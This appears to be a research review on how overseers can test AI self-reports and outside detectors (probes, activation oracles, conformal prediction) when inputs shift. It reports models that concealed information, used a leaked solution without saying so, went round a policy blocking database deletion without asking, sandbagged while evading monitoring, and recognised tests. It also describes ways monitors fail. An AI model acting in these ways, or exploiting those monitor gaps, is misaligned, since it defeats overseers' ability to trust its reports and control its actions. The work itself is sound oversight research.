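An auditor who can't tell whether a model's admission of a fault is true could instead use an outside detector, a separate program that examines the model's inputs, activations or outputs and flags suspicious cases. Its result doesn't depend on how someone words a question, or on whether training has made the model less likely to report a fault. But people also build detectors from examples, so a detector, like the model, can fail on inputs unlike those examples.

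### Measuring distance from familiar inputs

An anomaly detector needs a reference set, a collection of inputs that the overseer considers ordinary. It scores how far each new input, or the activations it causes, lies from that set. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Here h is a list of numbers describing the new input, and μ is the average of such lists over the reference set. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. A deviation counts for more in directions where the reference inputs vary little.

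Suppose h contains two numbers. In the reference set, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in straight-line distance. But the two numbers normally rise and fall together, so D is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2). An overseer could set the alarm at the value of D that only 1% of ordinary inputs exceed, without needing any examples of unusual ones.

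*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) compared detectors of this general kind with networks' own uncertainty. The networks used records from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. To imitate corrupted data, the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000. Most of the networks became more confident, so their uncertainty was worse than guessing at separating corrupted records from clean ones. Hein's theorem about scaled-up inputs describes the same behaviour. Two models of the data itself avoided the problem. One was an autoencoder, which compresses each record, rebuilds it and measures the error.

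The researchers also left groups of patients, such as people with epilepsy, out of the training data and checked whether any method flagged them later. Only newborns stood out. The models of the data failed on the other groups too, though less badly than the networks did. They were better than the other methods at flagging records from other hospitals, which hardly overlapped with the training records. So a detector that catches a misplaced decimal point may still miss a new kind of patient.

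### Novel inputs and wrong answers

Missing a group of patients does harm only if the model makes more mistakes with them. A model may correctly answer an easy question in a format it has never seen, and it may get an ordinary-looking question wrong. For example, the question about Paris, Texas, contains only common words. Once the model mistakes it for a question about the French capital, its activations probably resemble those for any other question about that city, so a distance score would stay low.

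*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect novelty to be easier to detect than error. When the researchers plotted the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B on seven sets of questions, most tasks formed separate clusters, but right and wrong answers were much less visibly separated. The same limitation affected She's classifier, which could recognise specialist medical questions but not the ones the model would get wrong. An overseer who reviews every novel input will therefore check many good answers and still miss errors on familiar-looking questions.

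### The same output for a different reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch cases where a model's output looks normal but the model produced it in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center proposed it for problems like the guarded diamond, in which a model predicts what a security camera will show. On trusted recordings, the model predicts a video of the diamond because it represents the diamond as being there. After a theft hidden by a faked camera feed, it predicts the same video because it represents the feed as faked. A detector that compared these reasons could flag the fake even if nobody had imagined that method of tampering.

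To build an outside detector, a researcher would first collect outputs on trusted data and identify the internal parts of the network that account for them. On a new input, the detector would check whether the same parts still account for the output, and raise an alarm if they don't. A version that needs less computation only measures how far the activations are from those on trusted data, without identifying which parts account for the output. It can show that the model's internal state is unusual, but not that the unusual part affected the output.

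It is hard to define "the same reason" broadly enough that harmless changes, such as new lighting in the vault, don't set off the alarm, but narrowly enough that the faked feed does. Azizian's clusters suggest that the simpler version would raise many false alarms, because a change of subject alone moves the activations a long way. Ferrara's probe learned to detect altered processing from labelled examples of alterations, but a mechanistic detector has only trusted data to learn from. It could also miss the mistake about Paris, because the model may retrieve the wrong city's population in the same way as it retrieves a right answer.

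The stricter version also requires explaining why a model produces an output, which has proved hard for large models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks to research that could help safety work within about 18 months.

### Do correctness probes work on new tasks?

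A probe trained on right and wrong answers is meant to detect errors rather than novelty. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared such a probe with asking the model. They gave questions with proposed answers to Llama 2 7B, then either applied the probe to its activations or asked it whether the answer was correct. The table gives the share of correct judgements, where guessing would score 50%. TruthfulQA is a set of questions for measuring how truthful a model is.

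| Method | TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on TruthfulQA | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Whole model fine-tuned on TruthfulQA | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Asking the model | 63.0% | 63.3% |

The probe did 19 percentage points better than asking the model on the questions it was trained for, but nine points worse on others. Training the probe on more than 40 datasets raised its accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task it had not seen, which was better than asking the model. About ten examples per dataset were enough, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples.

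However, Liu and colleagues took the wrong answers in this experiment from the other options in multiple-choice questions, or had another model write them, rather than using the model's own. The results therefore show how well each method judges statements, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to catch.

Azizian and colleagues did use models' own answers. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on others, but transfer to or from biology and maths was poor. Training a probe on six tasks and testing it on the seventh still lowered performance substantially. This looks less hopeful than Liu's result, though six tasks are far fewer than Liu's 40 datasets, and Liu's 70% accuracy still leaves many errors.

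The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title overstates the separation between tasks. A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations, and Azizian and colleagues treat two probes as nearly unrelated if the cosine similarity of their directions is below 0.5. But in 3,584 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity within 0.06 of zero, so a value of 0.3 or 0.4 could reflect a real shared signal. Similarity also explained only about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred.

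In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge the intermediate answers that a model reaches while reasoning. Their results show that transferring a probe can preserve its ranking of answers but not its calibration. The table gives the AUROC (ranking), then the ECE (calibration error), for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. GSM8K has school maths problems, MATH has harder ones, AIME is a difficult competition and KnowLogic has logic puzzles.

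| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes carried over well between GSM8K and MATH. Transfer from logic to maths, which Zhang and colleagues call unstable, mostly harmed calibration. On AIME, the logic probe ranked answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME itself, which had an AUROC of 0.80, but its calibration error was three times as high. An overseer could partly correct that by checking a sample of new answers and shifting the scores. That would not help the GSM8K probe on logic puzzles, where it was close to chance.

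### What a probe adds to the text

A probe may detect only what anyone could see in the model's written reasoning, such as its length. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this with two Qwen3 models on hard maths problems. Their probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked or abandoned a step, reached 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The probe's lead was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to require as evidence that it used information in the activations.

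The probe also detected some kinds of failure much better than others. Subhnil and colleagues sorted the failures by restarting the model's reasoning from several points and recording how often it then reached the right answer. A miss here means that the probe gave a wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right. In the larger model, the probe missed 47% of wrong answers when the model could still have succeeded from every point tested. It missed 81% when one step had ruined a promising attempt, and about the same share when the problem was beyond the model from the start. The probe was well calibrated overall because most of the answers it saw were right.

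The probe was least useful on problems beyond the model's ability, where an overseer would most want a warning because they were the most common kind of failure. The activations did contain more information, since another probe, trained on how often the restarted attempts succeeded, scored ruined attempts lower than recoverable ones, whereas the original probe did the reverse. The two probes differed in other ways too, but the result shows that a probe's output depends on its training as well as on what the model represents.

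### Predicting behaviour before the answer

Instead of asking a model to predict its own behavior, researchers can also use a probe to predict it. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A probe predicted only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set so that at least 90% of such predictions were right on a separate set of examples.

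One probe, tested on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, made a prediction for 83% of them about whether the model would refuse. Probes that predicted whether the model would abstain made predictions for 44% and 15% of the questions in two sets that included unanswerable ones. More than 90% of these predictions were right. Other probes predicted whether an answer would break a required format. Probes for low confidence made a prediction for only about 4% of questions, and probes failed to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Ashok and May attribute that failure to the model lacking the knowledge needed to recognise the error.

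The method's mathematical guarantee requires new prompts to be exchangeable with the examples used to set the threshold, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Unusual inputs break that condition. Using the predictions to skip the model's written reasoning cut computation by 65% with no loss of accuracy on average. On datasets that the probes had not trained on, it cut computation by 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The two results cover different tasks, but the difference is what we would expect if the probes made predictions too readily on unfamiliar data.

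Gondil's models also predicted their own refusals well, but they were tested on different requests and had to make a prediction for every one. The two sets of results therefore don't show whether a probe or the model itself predicts refusals better.

### Turning activations into words

A probe answers one question fixed in advance, which is a drawback when nobody knows what might go wrong. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, feed it an activation v by adding v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the prompt, after rescaling v to the same length as h:

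h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

This resembles concept injection, but the purpose is to get a description of v. The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about system prompts, making yes-or-no classifications and guessing the words around an activation. They then tested the oracles on models that conceal information.

In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, where the model followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The strongest text-only method had the model continue a message beginning "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat that method in two of three tests, so reading activations was not always better than a well-chosen prompt.

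The oracle is also a language model, and its stated confidence can be as uninformative as that of the models it describes. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the secret-word task. None gave a useful answer when asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. One oracle stated 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, although its repeated answers agreed 75% of the time for the right one and 10% for the wrong one. Agreement among 20 answers gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers.

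The oracles did even better when they scored a list of 20 candidate words instead of writing freely, but an overseer can't list candidates for a failure nobody has foreseen. Accuracy also depended on which layer the activations came from. One oracle named the right word 41% of the time using activations from three quarters of the way through the network, but only 6% of the time using those from the middle. An overseer would need known answers to find out which layer works.

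Training an oracle on the model it will monitor can make the oracle worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested oracles on models that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still find the word inside that last oracle. Perhaps the oracle learned to ignore the signal because it was present in every training example and so never helped answer a question. A developer who regularly retrains an oracle on a deployed model could teach the oracle to ignore a persistent fault in the same way.

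Another tool, the natural language autoencoder, works without asking the model questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

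The reward does not require the descriptions to be true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four released autoencoders and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were either unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had been processing. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description offered three other names. Even so, another model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. When the researchers trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as the rebuilt activations improved. A different reward slowed this increase but did not stop models from making things up.

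These percentages probably overstate how often a description is wrong about the model, because a description can be right even when nothing in the prompt supports it. For example, a model might believe it is being tested without any sign of a test in the prompt, and auditors hope to find such beliefs. But they have no easy way to tell an unspoken belief from a made-up one. When the input is garbled or otherwise strange, a strange description is equally hard to interpret.

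Even so, Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Do detectors and self-reports miss the same cases?

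An overseer could use both a detector and a self-report, and review an input if either raises an alarm. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of bad cases that each one misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )

If an outside detector and the model's self-report each miss 30% of bad cases, and the misses are independent, only 9% of bad cases get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% do. If both always miss the same cases, 30% do, and the second signal adds false alarms without catching any more bad cases.

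Estimating ρ requires a record of which cases each method missed, which average scores like those in Liu's comparison don't provide, but there is some indirect evidence. Subhnil and colleagues got better predictions when they added their probe's score to the 11 text features, so the probe added information that those features lacked. Torrielli and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which activations predicted whether an answer was right, while the model's written confidence gave almost no information about correctness or depended on a nearly unrelated signal. This suggests that activations and written confidence can make different errors, but a self-report that carries almost no information isn't worth adding, even if its errors are independent.

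When a model misunderstands its input, a detector that reads the model's activations is likely to miss the same errors the model misses. An attack on those activations can also mislead several detectors at once. Khanmohammadi's altered images misled probes and other internal measures, but had much less effect on a separate checking model that the attacker couldn't access.

Checks that don't involve a model should be the most independent. Software can detect a missing scan by counting the files attached to a message, even when the model describes the scan in detail. But this check would not catch a scan that belongs to the wrong patient. Even after being trained to report that kind of fault, Ahmed's models still accepted about a quarter of the images that had it.

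## When can a self-report be relied on in a new deployment?

However good the outside checks are, an overseer will sometimes have to decide how much to trust a model's report that something is wrong, or that nothing is. The report is evidence only if the model is more likely to make it in one of these situations than in the other. An overseer who knows how much more likely can calculate how strong the evidence is.

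### What a warning is worth, and what silence is worth

Call a case compromised if something has gone wrong that the overseer would want to know about, such as someone else inserting text into the model's reply. Let d be the detection rate, the share of compromised cases that the model flags, and f the false alarm rate, the share of sound cases that it flags anyway. Then

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | compromised) / P(report | sound)

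The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is d / f for a warning and (1 − d) / (1 − f) for silence.

If 100 of 10,000 cases are compromised and the model flags 35% of these with no false alarms, as Claude Opus 4.5 did at best in the basic test of inserted text, 65 compromised cases remain among the 9,965 it did not flag. The risk that an unflagged case is compromised is then 0.65%, down from 1% before the model was asked. At a detection rate of 9%, the worst in that test, the risk is 0.91%, so the unflagged cases still need almost as much checking as before.

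A warning from the same model would be conclusive, because the model never flags a sound case. If it instead flagged 5% of sound cases, there would be 35 true warnings and 495 false ones, so a warning would raise the chance that a case is compromised to about 6.6%. That is far from proof, but it would help reviewers decide where to look, since they would find 35 compromised cases among the 530 flagged ones and only about five among 530 chosen at random.

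A model's admission of a problem is usually more informative than its silence. If the model detects a fraction d of compromised cases, its silence can divide the odds that a case is compromised by at most 1 / (1 − d). It must therefore detect at least 90% of compromised cases before its silence can cut those odds tenfold.

False alarms can remove this difference, because a warning also becomes worthless as the false-alarm rate f rises towards the detection rate d. With an introspection adapter attached, for example, models that deliberately underperformed reported doing so only about twice as often as models that didn't, so such a report would raise a 1% risk to about 2%. If detection is very good, silence can move the odds more than a warning does. With d at 95% and f at 20%, a warning multiplies the odds by 4.75, but silence divides them by 16. For any model that does better than chance,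 a warning moves the odds more than silence does only if f is below 1 − d.

Asking again may not help, because a model that has misread its input will probably misread it the same way each time. If its errors were instead independent, and it detected 35% of problems with no false alarms, five denials would lower the risk of a problem from 1% to about 0.12%.

A model's failure to mention something is even weaker evidence when nobody has asked about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes coding tasks in which the files contained a leaked solution. Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A final message that doesn't mention a leaked solution is therefore weak evidence that the model worked the answer out itself.

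### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Stated confidence allows a finer decision than a yes-or-no warning. In the simplest system, the model acts when its confidence p is above a threshold and passes the case to a person otherwise. If a check costs r and an error costs e, a check is worthwhile when (1 − p)e > r, which means when

p < 1 − r / e

If a check costs £5 and an error costs £100, the model should send every case below 95% confidence for checking. This rule requires calibrated confidence: answers given with 95% confidence must be right about 95% of the time.

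A model's coverage is the share of cases it handles alone. Lowering coverage should raise accuracy on the cases that remain. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. If only its 600 most confident answers go straight to users, and 95% of those are right, 30 errors reach users. Reviewers check the other 400 answers, which contain the remaining 170 errors. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, those 400 answers would contain only about 80 errors.

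Zollo and colleagues made reasoning models abstain on between 5% and 90% of questions and measured their accuracy on the rest. When stated confidence determined which questions to skip, accuracy rose slowly and stopped rising once the models skipped about half. Accuracy rose much more when the choice was based on a predictor the researchers had trained on agreement between repeated answers.

Companies without access to a model's activations can use a version of that predictor that runs the question and answer through a separate small model. On questions like those used for tuning, this version had an average calibration error of 0.083, compared with 0.268 for stated confidence, and an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.635.

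Routing fails when the model is highly confident in wrong answers. Suppose another 100 questions, of a new kind that the model misreads, are added to the 1,000. The model answers all 100 with 97% confidence, so they all pass the threshold, but 60 of the answers are wrong. Errors reaching users triple from 30 to 90, while the share of cases going to reviewers falls from 40% to 36%, so the system appears to be running more smoothly. Something similar could happen on specialist medical questions like those on which confidence became no better than chance at predicting correctness.

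### A guarantee that depends on familiar inputs

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It returns a set of possible answers that will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The overseer first collects n calibration questions with known answers and gives each a score:

Sᵢ = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right answer

The overseer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, where n is the number of calibration questions and α is the failure rate the overseer will accept. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

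This works because, if the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, since a poor model produces larger sets. An overseer could let the model act alone whenever the set contains a single answer.

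However, the guarantee holds only on average across inputs. If 1% of inputs are unusual, the set could miss the right answer on all of them and still meet the 90% target by including it on 91% of the rest. Like the guarantee for Ashok and May's probes, this one also requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, and a change in the kind of question breaks this condition.

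Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated 16 open models on one exam subject and tested them on another, for each of the 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several did on more than half.

One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes this as a prominent way to restore coverage when the mix of inputs changes. The weight of calibration question i becomes

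rᵢ / (r₁ + … + rₙ + r_new)

where r is how many times more common a question like that is in the new setting than in the old one. The overseer can estimate r by training a classifier to tell new questions from old ones. With exact values of r, the guarantee returns, provided that the same question would still have the same right answer.

The new question also has a weight, and the method treats its score as infinite because the score is unknown. If 99 calibration questions each have r = 1 and the new question has r = 20, the new question has 20/119, or 17%, of the total weight. That exceeds the 10% allowed for failures, so the cut-off becomes infinite. The set then includes every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the set useless.

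Lin and colleagues avoid this by replacing r_new with the largest weight among the calibration questions. Their method raised the median coverage of every model, helped most where the standard method had fallen furthest short, and made the sets only modestly larger. But it gives up the exact guarantee. Coverage can fall below the target by an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave in the new setting, which can't be measured without some correct answers from there. The method also needs a batch of new questions in advance, though not their answers.

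If none of the calibration questions had a missing scan, reweighting can't correct for missing scans, because there are no such cases to give more weight to. A diagnosis question without its scan also has no right answer to include in the calibration set unless "cannot tell" is one of the options.

### When only the settings change

The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, the constant that divides the model's scores. Operators often adjust both settings.

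Lowering the temperature makes probabilities more extreme. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 85% and 15% at a temperature of 1, it gives them 97% and 3% at 0.5. A cut-off that keeps every answer above 10% therefore keeps both answers at 1 but only the first at 0.5, although the model ranks them the same way.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models with 12 combinations of settings. On a set of hard exam questions, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and deployment used the same settings, 63.9% when the settings differed, and 50.8% with the worst calibration settings for each model. Coverage fell much less on common-sense questions (91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%) and less still on a set of phone commands. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting how harmful a change in settings would be.

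Using the highest cut-off from all 12 combinations restored the target in nearly every case, but made the sets larger. The study recommends that evaluators state which settings they assume, report how sensitive the results are to a mismatch, and include a suitable cautious method when the settings are unknown. Because the study used answer probabilities, it doesn't show how much written confidence would change. But any threshold on probabilities needs rechecking after a change in settings.

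### How to test reports before relying on them

The first step is to sort test inputs into kinds, using features such as language, subject, document type and fault, and to leave out whole kinds when choosing prompts, thresholds or corrections. A random split puts inputs of each kind in both the tuning and test sets, so it measures performance only on familiar kinds. With seven kinds, an overseer can tune on six, test on the seventh, and repeat until each kind has been left out once. The worst of the seven results is a safer guide to performance on an eighth kind than their average.

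Each kind of input then needs its own scores for accuracy, average confidence, ranking, detection and false alarms. An overall score can hide the cases that matter, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts of its own refusals. With 100 faulty inputs of one kind, a measured detection rate of 35% has a standard error of about five points, which is precise enough to tell a useful self-report from a useless one.

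A tester can easily produce missing or malformed inputs by removing an attachment, cutting a file short, deleting a number from a problem or swapping in another patient's scan. Each type of fault needs a separate score because a model that learns to report one may still miss the others, as the models trained only on black images did.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes more test cases than measuring the detection rate. If 1% of cases are compromised and the model detects 35% of them, half of its warnings will be true only if it wrongly flags about 0.35% of sound cases. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than that, a tester needs about 850 sound cases with no false alarms. The tests should also use the exact question planned for deployment, because changing the wording can make the same model's reports useless.

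Overseers should repeat the tests after every update to the model, its settings or the surrounding software. They can't rely on good task performance instead, because the models in Feng's study solved similar shares of puzzles but differed widely in how often they admitted failure.

Even a careful test may not predict behaviour in use if the model can recognise it as a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model correctly picked out real deployment data 95% of the time when asked to compare it with a synthetic copy. The institute concluded that it could not be confident that good results in its tests represented behaviour in deployment. Those tests concerned sabotage of safety research rather than self-reports, but the same doubt applies to a model that reports faults more carefully when it suspects a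 test.

Real inputs with faults added are better test material than invented ones. After launch, people should keep checking a random sample of the cases the model didn't flag, since reviewing only the flagged cases won't show what it misses. The sample has to be large, because even if 300 unflagged cases are all sound, the true rate of problems among unflagged cases could still be as high as 1%.

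### Does calibration carry over to a new agent?

Two studies tested outside predictors of an agent's success, which are subject to the same change of setting as a self-report. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) compared ways of estimating success on GAIA, a difficult set of tasks for AI assistants. Predictors trained on a single other domain had calibration errors of about 0.26, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for those trained on GAIA. A predictor trained on a varied mix of other domains had the lowest error. The predictors were weaker at ranking successes above failures, with AUROCs of about 0.62 for those trained on a single other domain and 0.62 to 0.69 for those trained on GAIA.

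In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) changed the agent instead of the tasks. The audit used 4,989 attempts by ten models at 500 software repairs. A predictor trained on runs by some of the models monitored a run by a different model and stopped the run once the predictor was at least 95% confident of success or failure. Cao compared that confidence with the actual outcomes.

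Calibration did not break down in general. The same predictor's errors on two new models typically differed by only 2 to 4 percentage points. But two errors persisted in every check within the set of repairs. The predictor was overconfident by about 14 points when it forecast success for GPT-5 mini, and by about 11 points when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures account for differences in how often the models succeed.

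A second set of tasks did not confirm either error. In one case the predictor's confidence never rose high enough to stop a run, so the errors may come from the combination of model and benchmark rather than from the models themselves. Either way, a predictor that transfers well on average may still be inaccurate on the next agent. Checking about 60 of that agent's runs would give a standard error of around five points, small enough to detect an error of 14 points.

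### What developers say about self-reports

Anthropic openly uses self-reports in one area, its model welfare assessments, and qualifies them heavily. It interviewed Mythos 5.1 about the model's circumstances, running about 25 interviews for each of 41 starting questions. In these interviews, 89.8% of responses included a caveat that the model's reports were unreliable because it lacks strong introspective abilities, and 93.9% included a caveat that its positive answers might result only from its training.

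Anthropic does not think the remark about training reflects advanced self-awareness, and suggests the model may have picked it up from discussions in its training data. A disclaimer that appears in nine out of ten responses also can't help a reader decide which ones to doubt. Anthropic combines the interviews with measures of behaviour, but acknowledges it can't yet cleanly separate welfare from the effects of character, tone and awareness of being tested.

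The evidence on Claude Opus 5 shows that a good result on one test doesn't guarantee reliable self-reports elsewhere. In one test, the model had to use a command-line tool absent from its training, after a teammate had suggested a command that wouldn't work. It almost always read the documentation instead of guessing, and scored close to the maximum. It also reported the planted faults, including missing values, in every data-analysis task. Yet Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. On factual questions without a search tool, it gave more right answers than Opus 4.8 but also more wrong ones.

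For its safety assessment, Anthropic also looked for problems without relying on the model's account of itself. It used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations of an earlier version of Opus 5. In one case, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a live database, and the model used a workaround without asking. The descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had already approved, though nobody had. Such descriptions can be made up, but if these were accurate, the model could have sincerely but wrongly reported that it had permission.

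OpenAI is similarly cautious about written reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. It later clarified its alignment tests, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It has also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools.
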